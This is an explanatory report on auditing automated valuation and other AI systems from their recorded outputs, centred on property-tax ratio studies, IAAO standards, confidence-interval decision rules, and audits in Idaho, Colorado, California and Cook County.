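# Auditing AI system outputs for accuracy and uniformity without access to the model

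## What it means to audit a system from its outputs alone

An outcome audit checks a system by comparing its recorded outputs with what later proved true. The auditor doesn't see the code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Property tax oversight in North America has worked this way for decades. Local officials estimate the value of every home, and auditors compare those estimates with the prices at which some of the homes later sell. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) often work similarly, with a record of a model's decisions but no access to the confidential model itself.

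Suppose a county of 20,000 homes licenses a valuation model from a private vendor, and the contract forbids the county to disclose how the model works. A resident suspects that the model overvalues small houses. She can get the public tax roll, which lists every property's assessed value, and a public list of prices for the 1,000 homes sold during the year. She matches them by address and gets 1,000 pairs of assessed values and sale prices, but she still doesn't know how the model treats features such as a second bathroom.

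### What an auditor can reach

If the vendor gave her query access, the resident could choose the inputs. She could enter the same house twice, changing only the neighborhood, and see whether the value changes. AI researchers usually call this black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to query a system with inputs and analyze its outputs.

Inside access would let the auditor examine the model itself. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that in a neural network this means the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. In a simpler valuation model it might mean a list of coefficients, such as a dollar amount per square foot. Both papers group source code with documentation and other development records, but the code for a valuation formula is nearly the model itself, so it belongs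 with inside access.

Casper and co-authors use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the information surrounding a system, which covers the training data, the documents and the records of how people built and deployed it. The resident might learn from these that the vendor fitted the model to sales from before the local factory closed, which would be hard to guess from the coefficients alone.

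An auditor working from outputs alone has only a record of what the system did and cannot query it. The term "black-box" covers both this auditor and one who can query the system. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for algorithm audits, uses it for an auditor who "can only observe a sample of inputs and outputs", and found this to be the most common arrangement in audits of public-sector algorithms. In one such audit, of a risk-scoring tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the auditors needed court orders to get even the individual records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or response team that arrives after something has gone wrong.

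In an outcome audit, the auditor works from the system's record and cannot choose the inputs. If only two houses beside the rail yard sold this year, the resident has only two ratios for that location. With query access, she could test a hundred invented houses. She also loses the cleanest way to test for causes, which is to change one input and see whether the output changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of checking whether a system's recommendation for a person changes if that person's race is different. Real houses almost never differ in just one respect. For cases where researchers cannot manipulate the inputs, the paper suggests natural experiments, which are accidents in the data that come close to a controlled comparison. One example would be a boundary between two assessment districts that runs down the middle of a uniform street.

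The tax roll does have an advantage over querying the model, because it holds the values the county used, including any that an appraiser changed by hand after the model ran. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a related point about AI generally: internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behavior that never comes up in controlled testing.

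### Level and uniformity

To judge the system from her 1,000 pairs, the resident needs a figure to treat as true, called the reference value. For house assessments, this is the sale price. For other systems, it may be a later event, such as whether a borrower repaid, or an expert's opinion. Dividing the system's value by the reference value gives a ratio. If the county assessed a house at $190,000 and it sold for $200,000, the ratio is 0.95. Assessors call the analysis of many such ratios a ratio study.

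The *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) is a draft from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body whose standards many oversight agencies have adopted, and is meant to replace the 2013 edition. It treats market value as a concept from economic theory that nobody can observe directly. A single sale price is only an indication of that value, because a buyer in a hurry may pay too much or a seller may have a private reason to accept less. According to the draft, ratio statistics, which describe groups of properties, therefore cannot show whether the county has valued any individual property correctly. The resident may be able to use them to show that the county overvalues small houses, but not that it overvalued hers.

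Accuracy for a group has two parts, level and uniformity. Level is the typical ratio, usually the median, and uniformity is how closely the individual ratios cluster around it. A system can do well on level and badly on uniformity. Suppose four houses each sold for $200,000. One model valued them at $196,000, $198,000, $202,000 and $204,000, and another valued them at $140,000, $180,000, $220,000 and $260,000. For both models, the median and average ratios of value to sale price are 1.00. But at a tax rate of 1 percent, under the second model's values, one owner would owe $1,400 and another $2,600 on houses that sold for the same price.

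Poor uniformity is also the harder fault to correct. If every ratio in a county were 0.80, the assessor could fix them by raising all values by a quarter, and if the tax rate fell to match, nobody's bill would change. Multiplying every value by the same number would not fix the second model, because its ratios differ from one another.

Errors can also follow a pattern, as they do in American property tax assessments. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million sales across 95 percent of US counties in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*. Buyers tour a house, inspect it and negotiate, while most assessors work from a short list of recorded features. Because assessors have so little information, their estimates drift toward the middle of the local market, so on average they value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low. This makes the assessments regressive, even if no one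 intended it. The resident's suspicion about small houses is therefore a reasonable starting point, but corruption and legal caps on increases can produce the same pattern, and she can't identify the cause from her ratios alone.

### From the homes that sold to the homes that did not

The resident has ratios for a sample of 1,000 sold homes and wants to draw conclusions about the population, which is all 20,000 homes in the county. A different 1,000 sales would have given a slightly different median, and a confidence interval indicates how large that difference could plausibly be.

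A smaller sample makes this easier to see. Suppose only 100 homes sold, their median ratio is 0.93, and the law requires a median of at least 0.95. The resident ranks the 100 ratios from lowest to highest. If the sold homes were a random draw, each had an even chance of falling below the true median of the whole county, so the number that fell below it behaves like the number of tails in 100 coin tosses, which is between 42 and 58 about 91 percent of the time. The true median therefore lies between the 42nd and the 59th ratio in about 91 percent of such samples. If those two ratios are 0.90 and 0.96, she has an interval at roughly 90 percent confidence. The county appears to have failed, but because the interval extends above 0.95, she cannot rule out that it complies.

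With her full 1,000 sales, the same reasoning gives an interval from the 474th ratio to the 527th. These are much closer together, perhaps 0.92 and 0.94, so the whole interval is now below the legal minimum. Greater uniformity would also narrow the interval, because the result would depend less on which sales happened to be in the sample.

However, the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. House sales are not a random sample, as the IAAO draft acknowledges, and the interval does not correct for a sample that includes hardly any houses of a particular kind.

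### Assessors and the agencies that check them

In the United States, an assessor is the local official, usually of a county, who values property for tax. The county then levies tax in proportion to those values, less any exemptions, credits or caps. Assessors rarely appraise houses one at a time, because doing so is impractical for tax purposes except for unusual properties. Instead they use mass appraisal, which IAAO's *Standard on Mass Appraisal of Real Property* (2025) defines as valuing a group of properties as of a given date with common data, standardized methods and statistical testing. Under the same standard, assessors should not base a parcel's value solely on its own sale price. The validity of any later ratio study depends on their following this rule.

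The agencies that oversee assessors, usually state departments, run their own ratio studies. Based on the results, they can order a county to revalue its property or can equalize its assessments, which means adjusting them to a common level. Many of these agencies also advise the offices they measure, and IAAO acknowledges in its draft that the two roles may conflict.

The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026), for example, uses 90 percent confidence intervals to test the level of five main categories of property in each county. A category that fails faces state equalization the following year, unless a follow-up study finds that the new values have reached an acceptable level. The commission also computes 80 percent intervals, which are narrower and so easier to fail. If a category fails only on those, the commission notes it in the county's report but does not refer it to the State Board of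 Equalization. Relying on the wider intervals for referrals favors the counties but lets some real failures through.

It is less clear how much property valuation AI now does. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 IAAO survey in which 16 percent of assessors' offices used an automated valuation model (AVM), a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates property values. They caution that IAAO's surveys are not representative. The other offices used tables that add a set dollar amount per bedroom or square foot, comparable sales picked by staff, or other methods. About a quarter of respondents thought AVM values would be difficult to explain to taxpayers, and about a fifth raised concerns about money or expertise. The most common objection was that existing methods worked at least as well, but considerable research contradicts this.

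Individual offices have since gone further. IAAO's *A Review of the Methods, Applications, and Challenges of Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that by January 2022 Nova Scotia's assessment corporation had become the first in Canada to publish a tax roll with AI-based valuations, and that British Columbia's had used machine learning to value manufactured homes. Riverside County in California signed a five-year contract with the vendor C3 AI in 2023, after a pilot in which the software sped up appraisal by 40 percent, according to *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Salt Lake County's *Use of AI for Tax Valuation* describes a more modest use, a $77,000 project in which neural networks are meant to help appraisers catch errors before an annual deadline.

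In the summer of 2026, California's oversight agency, the State Board of Equalization, was still trying to learn about assessors' use of AI. In *Proposal for Informational Hearing at the November 20, 2026 Board Meeting*, Schaefer (2026) told fellow board members that many assessors were already trying AI, "with mixed results", and wanted witnesses to address whether its analysis is accurate, reproducible and explicable. A ratio study could test accuracy before the hearing, since it needs only assessed values and sale prices.

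### Why the models stay confidential

Commercial secrecy is the most common reason given for denying access to a model in disputes over property assessment. When Dennis Duffy, a homeowner in Nassau County, New York, asked in 2019 for the algorithm behind the county's new home values, the county replied that it was part of a vendor's licensed software and a trade secret. Newsday reported that the state's open-government committee disagreed because the algorithm made important government decisions. Duffy sued, and the county dropped its trade-secret claim and handed over more than 200 pages of computer code. The code was printed, so Duffy could not run it, and according to Newsday he called it "indecipherable" despite having degrees in mathematics and computer software. Access to the code hardly helped him tell whether the home values were right.

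A Toronto homeowner asked Ontario's Municipal Property Assessment Corporation (MPAC), which values more than five million properties, for the model behind his assessment and for data on sales in his area. In *Order MO-3701* (2018), an adjudicator for the province's privacy commissioner let MPAC withhold the model's program files as trade secrets. MPAC sells valuations to lenders and insurers, and a competitor with the files could have copied the product at little cost. MPAC did release the model's ratio study file. Detailed sales data for the 99 properties he wanted were also available, for a fee of up to $1,188, so an auditor may have to pay even for the data needed to check outcomes.

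Agencies also fear that people who know a formula will game it. This argument is more familiar from policing. In a New York records case, *2017 NY Slip Op 32716(U)* (2017), the party seeking records of a predictive policing system had to argue that knowing the algorithm would give criminals no advantage. The argument seems weaker for assessing houses, because their size and location are hard to fake. Often agencies give no reason for withholding their methods. Smith and colleagues note that the vast majority of assessors' offices publish nothing about theirs. AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs as competition has increased, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

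Like the Toronto homeowner, the resident of the invented county has ratios but no formula. Either could ask whether the typical value is too high or whether small houses bear more than their share. They could also ask whether the model considers who lives in a neighborhood, whether unsold homes fare as well as sold ones, or whether next year's version will behave like this year's. Which of these questions can an audit of outcomes answer?

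## How a ratio study measures accuracy and uniformity

A ratio study can answer two of those questions: whether the typical assessment is too high, and whether owners of cheap houses pay more than their share of the tax. The statistics are simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Choosing which sales to include is harder, as is deciding how bad a result must be before anyone acts on it. IAAO's May 2026 draft gives the formulas, the accepted ranges and a worked example of 54 sales, which is less straightforward than it looks.

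### The seven steps

IAAO divides a ratio study into seven steps: define the purpose, design the study, collect and prepare the market data, draw the sample, divide it into groups, run the statistics, and report the results. Analysts follow this order loosely and often repeat a step.

The resident of the invented county would start with her purpose, because the rest of the study depends on it. She suspects that the county overvalues small houses, so she needs enough sales of small houses to compare them with large ones. An oversight agency that may have to correct a whole county instead needs samples that match the legal classes of property. When the resident designs her study, she chooses the period of sales and the values to test. She should use the county's estimates of market value, because a value held down by a legal cap will produce a low ratio even if the assessor judged the house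 perfectly.

Preparing the sales data takes the most judgment. A sale belongs in the study only if it was at arm's length, meaning that buyer and seller were unrelated and neither was under pressure. In its 2013 standard, IAAO lists sales that an analyst can normally leave out, such as those between relatives, under a court order, or to a charity or government agency. The house must also be the same as when the county valued it. If the owner added a second story between the assessment and the sale, the assessed value and the sale price are for different houses.

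The analyst may need to adjust the sale price by subtracting the value of any furniture or equipment that came with the house, then correcting for market changes between the assessment date and the sale. Suppose the county values every house as of January 1, prices rise 6 percent by October, and a house sells that month for $212,000. The adjusted price is $200,000. Without this correction, ratios from sales after the assessment date would be too low in a rising market, and the county would seem to undervalue its houses.

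The resident takes every valid sale from the period as her sample and divides the sales into groups, or strata, by neighborhood, age or size. A county with a median ratio of 1.00 could have one neighborhood at 0.85 and another at 1.15, and only the grouping would reveal the difference.

The analyst first looks for outliers, which are ratios so extreme that they suggest a typing error or a sale that was not at arm's length. A common rule measures the width of the middle half of the ratios and flags any ratio more than 1.5 times that width beyond either end. In an example with 14 ratios, IAAO uses this rule to remove two, 1.850 and 2.500. The coefficient of dispersion (COD), the main measure of uniformity, then drops from 32.3 percent to 15.6 percent. The usual limit for houses is 15 percent, so the two sales account for nearly all of the excess. IAAO therefore wants analysts to investigate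 outliers before removing them. In samples of fewer than 30, they should remove no more than 10 percent of the ratios, or 20 percent in the most extreme cases, and IAAO's example removes 14 percent.

The report should state how many sales the analyst removed and why, give confidence intervals, and ideally explain where readers can find the data to repeat the study.

### Three measures of level

There are three ways to calculate the level of assessment, including the median and the mean. For five houses with ratios of 0.82, 0.92, 0.99, 1.05 and 1.15, the median is the middle ratio, 0.99, and the mean is the sum of the ratios divided by five, 0.986.

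The weighted mean is the total of the assessed values divided by the total of the sale prices, so an expensive house counts for more than a cheap one. In another of IAAO's examples, five houses have assessed values totaling $2,245,000 and prices totaling $2,333,000, which gives a weighted mean of 0.962. The ordinary mean of the same five ratios is 1.003. Most of the difference comes from one house that sold for $850,000 and has a ratio of 0.82. It has a fifth of the weight in the ordinary mean and 36 percent in the weighted mean.

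IAAO prefers the median for judging an assessor's work because one extreme ratio hardly changes it. The weighted mean gives more weight to properties with higher values, so it suits indirect equalization, in which a state corrects its estimate of a county's total tax base without changing individual assessments, usually to divide school funding fairly. If a county's assessments total $750 million and its weighted mean ratio is 0.75, the state treats the tax base as $1 billion.

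The target for level is 1.00, and IAAO accepts 0.90 to 1.10. For indirect equalization, the range is 0.95 to 1.05. Each neighborhood in a market area should also be within 5 percent of the overall level.

### The coefficient of dispersion

The COD is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median:

COD = 100 × (average of |ratio − median|) ÷ median

For the five ratios above, the median is 0.99 and the distances from it are 0.17, 0.07, 0, 0.06 and 0.16. The distances add up to 0.46, so the average distance is 0.092. Dividing that by 0.99 and multiplying by 100 gives a COD of 9.3 percent. For comparison, the two models that each valued four $200,000 houses have CODs of 1.5 and 20 percent.

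The acceptable ranges depend on the type of property. IAAO allows more scatter for farmland than for tract houses of the same age, because farmland is harder to value. The May 2026 draft changes several of the ranges that IAAO set in 2013.

| Type of property | COD range, 2013 (%) | COD range, May 2026 draft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer or similar homes | 5 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Other homes | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
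| Rural, seasonal or manufactured homes | 5 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Commercial property | 5 to 15, or 20 in smaller areas | 10 to 25, or 30 in less active markets |
| Vacant land | 5 to 25 | 10 to 20, or 30 in rural areas |
| Homes in distressed or emerging markets | no separate range | 10 to 25, or 35 in emerging markets |

The lower limits exist because a COD that is too low is itself a warning sign. According to a summary of the changes by IAAO (2026), critics had called the old minimum of 5 unrealistically low for most property other than houses.

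### Three measures of vertical equity

The COD measures how much ratios vary, but not whether they vary with the value of the house. If a county overvalues cheap houses by 10 percent and undervalues expensive ones by 10 percent, its COD will be about 10, which is well within the acceptable range, even though the owners of the cheap houses pay too much tax. To find this kind of error, the analyst has to compare ratios across the range of values. Assessments are regressive if cheap houses have the higher ratios, as in this example, and progressive if expensive houses do.

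The oldest of the three measures is the price-related differential (PRD):

PRD = mean ratio ÷ weighted mean ratio

If expensive houses have low ratios, they pull the weighted mean below the mean and the PRD rises above 1. The five houses with the $2,333,000 total have a PRD of 1.003 ÷ 0.962, or 1.04. The accepted range is 0.98 to 1.03, so this small sample looks regressive. IAAO explained in 2013 that the range is off-center because the mean has a slight upward bias that does not affect the weighted mean equally. The PRD is easy to compute, but a few very expensive sales can dominate it. It also has no simple formula for a confidence interval, so the analyst has to estimate one by resampling the data.

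The coefficient of price-related bias (PRB) is the slope of a line. For each house, the analyst computes how far its ratio is from the median, as a fraction of the median, and plots this against the logarithm of the house's value to base 2. Regression finds the straight line that fits the points best:

(ratio − median) ÷ median = constant + PRB × log₂(value)

Each step to the right on this scale doubles the value, so a PRB of −0.03 means that ratios fall by 3 percent when value doubles. The PRB should be between −0.05 and 0.05, and anything beyond −0.10 or 0.10 is unacceptable. Because the PRB assumes a straight line, it can fail to detect bias in a county that overvalues both its cheapest and its most expensive houses.

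The equation needs a value for each house, and nobody knows the true one. Using the sale price creates a false pattern. When a buyer overpays, the price goes up and the ratio goes down, so the house moves toward the expensive end with a low ratio, and the assessments look regressive. Using the assessed value creates the opposite pattern, because an overvalued house moves toward the expensive end with a high ratio. IAAO's solution is to average them:

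value proxy = ½ × sale price + ½ × (assessed value ÷ median ratio)

Dividing assessments by the median ratio puts them on the same scale as prices. In a county with a median ratio of 0.868, a house assessed at $320,000 that sold for $243,750 gets a proxy of about $306,000. The formula in the draft's appendix lacks the second ½, but the worked figures include it. The two false patterns cancel only if prices and assessments are about equally noisy.

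The Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI) is new in the drafts and uses the same proxy. The analyst sorts the sales by proxy and splits them into equal groups: halves for 20 to 50 sales, quarters for 51 to 500, and tenths for more than 500. With fewer than 20 sales, there is no VEI. The formula compares the two ends:

VEI = 100 × (median ratio of top group − median ratio of bottom group) ÷ overall median ratio

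The accepted range is −10 to 10 percent. A negative result points to regressive assessments and a positive one to progressive assessments. If the VEI is outside the range, the analyst computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the median of each end group. If the intervals overlap, the county passes. If they don't, the analyst measures the gap between them:

VEI Significance = 100 × (lower limit of the higher group − upper limit of the lower group) ÷ overall median ratio

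The county fails only if this gap is also more than 10 percent. Because the test allows for uncertainty in both groups at once, failing a county takes stronger evidence than a 90 percent confidence level suggests.

In 2013, IAAO advised against judging vertical equity by comparing the levels of different value groups, because of a boundary effect that is strongest in the highest and lowest groups. The VEI compares these two groups. Averaging price and assessment should reduce the effect, but only to the extent that their errors cancel.

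### Reading the 54 sales

The 54 houses in IAAO's example sold for between $237,000 and $1,289,000, and their ratios run from 0.35 to 1.36. An auditor would get these results:

| Measure | Accepted range | Result | Allowance for sampling error | Failure proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.868 | 90% interval: 0.787 to 0.984 | No |
| COD | 5 to 15% | 24.65% | 90% interval: 21.9 to 28.6% | Yes |
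| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.993 | None given | No |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.187 | 95% interval: 0.067 to 0.308 | Beyond 0.05, but not beyond 0.10 |
| VEI | −10 to 10% | 48.53% | VEI Significance: 17.57% | Yes |

The sample's median ratio of 0.868 is below the 0.90 minimum for appraisal level. When the 54 ratios are sorted from lowest to highest, the 90 percent confidence interval for the median goes from the 21st ratio, 0.787, to the 34th, 0.984. Part of that interval is above 0.90, so the county's true median could be acceptable, and the auditor cannot report a failure.

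The COD clearly fails the uniformity standard. Its whole interval is above 15 percent, and it would still be too high under the limit of 20 for rural homes. The result could be excused only by classifying the area as distressed or blighted, where the limit is 25, or as an emerging market, where formal practices for buying and selling property are still developing and the limit is 35. An auditor should therefore choose the classification before seeing the results.

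The results for vertical equity seem to contradict each other. According to the PRD, the county assesses cheap and expensive houses at almost the same ratio. According to the PRB, a house worth twice as much as another typically has a ratio about 0.16 higher. When houses are grouped by value for the VEI, the cheapest quarter has a median ratio of 0.728 and the most expensive quarter 1.149, so owners in the top quarter would pay 58 percent more tax per dollar of value than owners in the bottom quarter. This is the reverse of the usual American pattern.

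The measures disagree mainly because they rank the houses differently. The PRD weights houses by sale price alone, and the ratios in these data show little trend with sale price. If the PRB uses sale price instead of the averaged proxy, it falls from 0.187 to about 0.03, which is within range. With the same change, the VEI falls to about 25 percent and the intervals of the two end groups overlap, so the county passes on all three measures. The most expensive sale explains little of the disagreement, although its ratio is only 0.733 and the PRD is sensitive to such sales. Removing it changes the PRD only from 0.993 to 0.988.

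For example, three houses sold for $732,000, $787,500 and $795,000, which puts them in the top quarter by price. The county had assessed them at 50 to 66 percent of those prices. Averaging in the low assessments moves them down to the third quarter, and houses with ratios of 1.04, 1.24 and 1.25 replace them. The median ratio of the top quarter rises from 1.03 to 1.15. A similar exchange in the bottom quarter lowers its median ratio from 0.82 to 0.73.

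Which ranking is better depends on why the three ratios are so low. If the buyers overpaid, the houses were never worth that much and belong in the third quarter. If the county missed a renovation, the houses are expensive and have very low assessments, so moving them out of the top quarter hides the error. The sale prices and assessed values are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Because the ratios are so scattered, the assessments are plausibly noisier than the prices. If they are, the averaged proxy exaggerates the progressive tilt.

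VEI Significance does not resolve the question either, because it is calculated from the ranking and cannot detect an error in it. It does make chance in which houses sold an unlikely explanation for the difference. The interval for the bottom quarter ends at 0.848 and the interval for the top quarter begins at 1.000. The gap between them, divided by the overall median, is 17.57 percent. So even if the sample happened to understate the bottom group and overstate the top one, a difference well above 10 percent would remain.

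The group medians, from the cheapest quarter of houses to the most expensive, are 0.728, 0.862, 0.754 and 1.149. The ratios do not rise steadily with value, and the top quarter's median is much higher than the others, which the PRB's single slope does not show. An assessor looking for the fault should start with the most expensive houses, and IAAO recommends plotting the groups for this reason.

### When an oversight agency may act

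Under IAAO's decision rule, an agency should order a correction only if the whole confidence interval is outside the accepted range of 0.90 to 1.10. A county with a median of 0.88 and an interval from 0.81 to 0.95 gets no order, even though its median is below the range, because the interval overlaps it. A county with a median of 0.84 and an interval from 0.79 to 0.88 gets an order. The agency therefore has the burden of proving that the county failed.

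IAAO's reason is that an order can change the tax bills of everyone in the county. If a county is exactly at the lower limit, a 90 percent interval carries about a 5 percent risk of a wrongful order, because only an error in one direction would cause one. But IAAO acknowledges that failing to act when needed can be just as serious, and the rule makes that mistake much more likely.

It also favors inconsistent assessors, because scattered ratios produce a wide interval, which is more likely to overlap the accepted range. The county with the 54 sales avoids a finding on level partly because its uniformity is so poor. Suppose another county had the same median of 0.868, but its ratios were only a quarter as far from it. Its COD would be an excellent 6 percent, and its interval would run from about 0.85 to just under 0.90. The agency would have to act against this second county even though its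 assessments are more uniform.

To address this problem, IAAO first suggests enlarging the sample. If that is impossible, the agency can narrow the confidence interval by lowering the confidence level five percentage points each year the county's median remains out of range, to a minimum of 70 percent. Alternatively, it can act once the median has been out of range for five consecutive years. If the true median were exactly at the limit, each year's sample median would have an even chance of falling out of range, and this would happen five years in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

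For the COD, IAAO offers a simpler test whose cutoff doesn't rise when the ratios are more scattered. The agency sets the cutoff by multiplying the limit by a tolerance factor that depends only on the number of sales. With 54 sales and a limit of 15 percent, any COD above about 17.4 fails. The test assumes that the ratios follow a bell curve. Those in the example don't, but their COD of 24.65 is far enough above the cutoff that this probably doesn't matter.

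The agency can correct a failure of level by equalization, which means raising all values by 19 percent if the median ratio is 0.84. For a failure of uniformity, IAAO recommends ordering a revaluation instead.

### Idaho's results for 2025

*2025 Ratio Study* (Dornfest, 2026), prepared for Idaho's oversight agency, uses 28,800 sales and covers 132 categories of property, counting each county's separately. Sixteen categories in 14 counties failed the standard for level at 90 percent confidence, up from five categories the year before. For uniformity, 9.8 percent of the categories failed the COD standard and 43.2 percent failed the PRD standard, both lower than in the previous study.

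A COD standard alone would therefore have missed most of the vertical inequity that Idaho's PRD test flagged. Some of the 43.2 percent is probably noise, because the PRD is unreliable in small samples and several categories had only five to seven sales. But small samples cannot explain all of it. More than half of the 38 counties had a PRD outside 0.98 to 1.03 for vacant residential land, nearly all of them on the regressive side. One of them, Kootenai County, had 213 sales and a PRD of 1.11.

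Assessments were much more uniform for houses than for land. Across the state, 25,689 home sales had a COD of 8.0 percent and a PRD of 1.01, both well within IAAO's ranges. Manufactured homes without land had a COD of 27.5 percent.

According to Dornfest, if a category fails on level only at 80 percent confidence, the state reports it to the Board of Equalization once it has failed in three studies. Six categories failed only at 80 percent in the 2025 study, and none had yet done so three times. A borderline county can therefore remain out of compliance for years before anyone orders a correction.

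### A standard under revision

Idaho relies on the PRD for vertical equity, but IAAO has been trying to replace the PRD as the main test. IAAO (2025) released a complete rewrite of the 2013 standard for comment by December 15, 2025, with the VEI as its main measure of vertical equity. Many respondents objected that the VEI was the only measure discussed. In the second draft, of May 2026, IAAO kept the VEI as the primary measure for compliance but added a comparison with the PRD, the PRB and a measure adapted from income inequality research.

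The argument continued after the second draft. According to IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee chair reported on July 24 that most of the feedback concerned the VEI's role as the primary measure, its nature and the use of proxies. The board's consensus was that the VEI is the preferred method but that assessors can use the others. The committee was preparing a third draft for comment.

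The 2013 edition remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a final text. Under that edition, IAAO considers a county's assessments unacceptable on vertical equity only if the whole 95 percent interval for the PRB is above 0.10 or below -0.10. The interval for the 54 sales starts at 0.067, and their PRD is within range. The county in the example would therefore fail on vertical equity under the May 2026 draft but not under the 2013 edition.

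## The case that outcomes are enough

An auditor who runs a ratio study doesn't need to know how the county arrived at its values. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, thinks auditors in other fields don't need that kind of knowledge either. She wrote *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, in response to Casper and co-authors, who want auditors to have inside access. She argued that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever will fix the problem should find the faulty part.

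She uses the term "black box", but most of what she describes is an outcome audit. She gathers all the historical data she can get, sometimes with the help of regulators who insist on it, and examines how the system treated real people instead of relying on invented test cases.

### Why the model might not matter

A homeowner pays tax on the assessed value of her house, however the county calculated it. She pays the right amount if a crude table values her $200,000 house correctly, and a quarter too much if a well-designed formula values it at $250,000. O'Neil reasons the same way about an algorithm from the health company Optum, arguing that the point of the audit is to establish whether it treats Black patients badly.

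She also wants to keep auditing separate from repair. An auditor who sells repairs has a reason to find faults, or to find only those the auditor can fix. Oversight agencies that also advise assessors would fail that standard.

O'Neil doesn't ask for the system's reasoning to be sound, provided that the system consistently passes a set of discrimination tests. But a system may pass this year for reasons that won't hold next year, and an outcome audit will reveal the change only after people have received wrong results. Frequent audits shorten the delay without removing it. In property tax, the damage may be a year of wrong bills, which a county can refund, but other systems make mistakes that can't be undone.

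The same test also works whether the values come from a clerk, a table or a neural network. *A comparative study on artificial intelligence based automated valuation models* (IAAO Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) applied the standard ratio measures to traditional regression and seven kinds of machine-learning model, using data from Adams County in the United States, Belfast and Eindhoven. Models that combine many decision trees beat regression in all three places. Comparing the models by their internal workings would have been much harder, because a neural network has nothing equivalent to a regression's short list of coefficients.

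Results can also be compared across places and years. Chicago magazine collected CODs of 18.4 percent for Milwaukee and 7.4 percent for Madison, and reported that the COD for homes in Nassau County, New York, had doubled from 7.6 to 15.3 percent in about six years. Dennis Duffy could learn less than this from 200 pages of Nassau's code. But different analysts produced these figures, each with their own rules for excluding sales, and a few outliers can double a COD, so comparisons are safest when one analyst has calculated all the figures.

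Finally, auditing outcomes doesn't require anyone to reveal a trade secret. A competitor could hardly rebuild Ontario's valuation model from the ratio study file that the province's assessment corporation released to the Toronto homeowner.

### Colorado's yearly audits

Colorado comes close to putting O'Neil's argument into practice. Every year the state pays an independent firm to audit all of its counties. San Matteo Data Analytics' *2025 Property Assessment Study Yuma County* (2025) deals with a farming county, and the firm's *2025 Property Assessment Study Arapahoe County* (2025) with a large suburban one near Denver. The auditors held houses in both counties to the same standards:

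| Measure for homes | Standard | Yuma | Arapahoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | none | 130 | 17,935 |
| Median ratio | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COD | 15.99% or less | 13.47% | 1.91% |
| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Both counties passed, but Arapahoe's COD of 1.91 looks too good. It is well below IAAO's minimum, but Colorado sets only a maximum. Nearly identical houses often sell for prices more than 2 percent apart, so the county may have partly based its values on the same sale prices used to test them. The auditors did compare sold homes with unsold ones, by value per square foot and by change since the last reappraisal, and concluded that the county had treated them similarly. That is reassuring, but it doesn't explain the low COD. An auditor with the county's model and data could refit the model without those sales and check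 whether the COD stayed this low.

Colorado's auditors review procedures as well as outcomes, beginning with the assessor's decisions about which sales to count. In Yuma, they examined 31 sales that the county had disqualified and found a supportable reason for each. Without this kind of check, an assessor could improve the statistics by throwing out sales that made them worse.

Some property has no outcome to check. Yuma values its 1.4 million acres of farmland by using ten-year averages of yields and costs to estimate the land's yearly income, then dividing that income by a capitalization rate of 13 percent. The auditors confirmed that the county had applied this formula correctly, but they did not compare the results with market prices. Yuma also had too few commercial sales for a valid test, so the state excused it from that part of the audit.

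### A tax on railroads

A federal law from the 1970s, the 4-R Act, gives ratios a more direct role. It requires states to assess railroad property at the same percentage of market value as other commercial and industrial property. How assessors arrived at the values doesn't matter as long as the percentages match.

In California the percentage is well below 100, mainly because state law caps yearly increases in assessed value. Angelo (2026), in *4-R Act Equalization Ratio*, recommended that the State Board of Equalization assess railroads at 66.88 percent of market value for 2026-27. The estimate rests mostly on ratio studies of commercial and industrial property sold in 2024 in 45 counties. From these, the staff estimated that local assessors had assessed such real estate at 63.60 percent of its market value. Including business equipment and other personal property, at 98.01 percent, and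 state-assessed property, at 100 percent, raised the overall figure to 66.88 percent.

The previous year's ratio was 58.40 percent, so a railroad with property worth $100 million would pay tax on $66.88 million instead of $58.40 million, an increase of about 15 percent. Angelo gives no reason for the rise, which could come from falling commercial prices or a different mix of sales. The county ratios run from 28 percent in San Benito to 90 percent in San Francisco. Angelo warns that a county's figure can change from year to year depending on which properties sell, but says the statewide estimate is reliable. A railroad facing a 15 percent increase might want more evidence that it is reliable.

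### Cook County from the outside

Outsiders have been auditing property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, since 1972. That year Arthur Lyons, an economist at the University of Illinois, studied two neighborhoods for a community group, and many Black homeowners won lower assessments as a result. In August 1978 he reported that the assessor was valuing most small homes at a much higher rate than large ones. The following April, five of his graduate students compared six mostly white neighborhoods with six Black ones. According to *Discrimination in property assessment*, a 1979 article in the magazine Illinois Issues, the assessor had undervalued almost every home in the white neighborhoods and overvalued many in the Black ones. Taxes in the Black neighborhoods were sometimes three times as high as those on comparable property in the white ones.

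Thomas Tully, then the assessor, had refused to let anyone examine the computer program or its data, according to Strong Towns' *What Algorithms Get Wrong About Taxes (and What Humans Fail To Fix)*. The students spent about 1,250 hours on office records and a computer tape of assessments and sale prices that the assessor's office had prepared for the state. Tully's successor, Thomas Hynes, called the research faulty without offering much evidence, then postponed that year's assessments to have the process examined.

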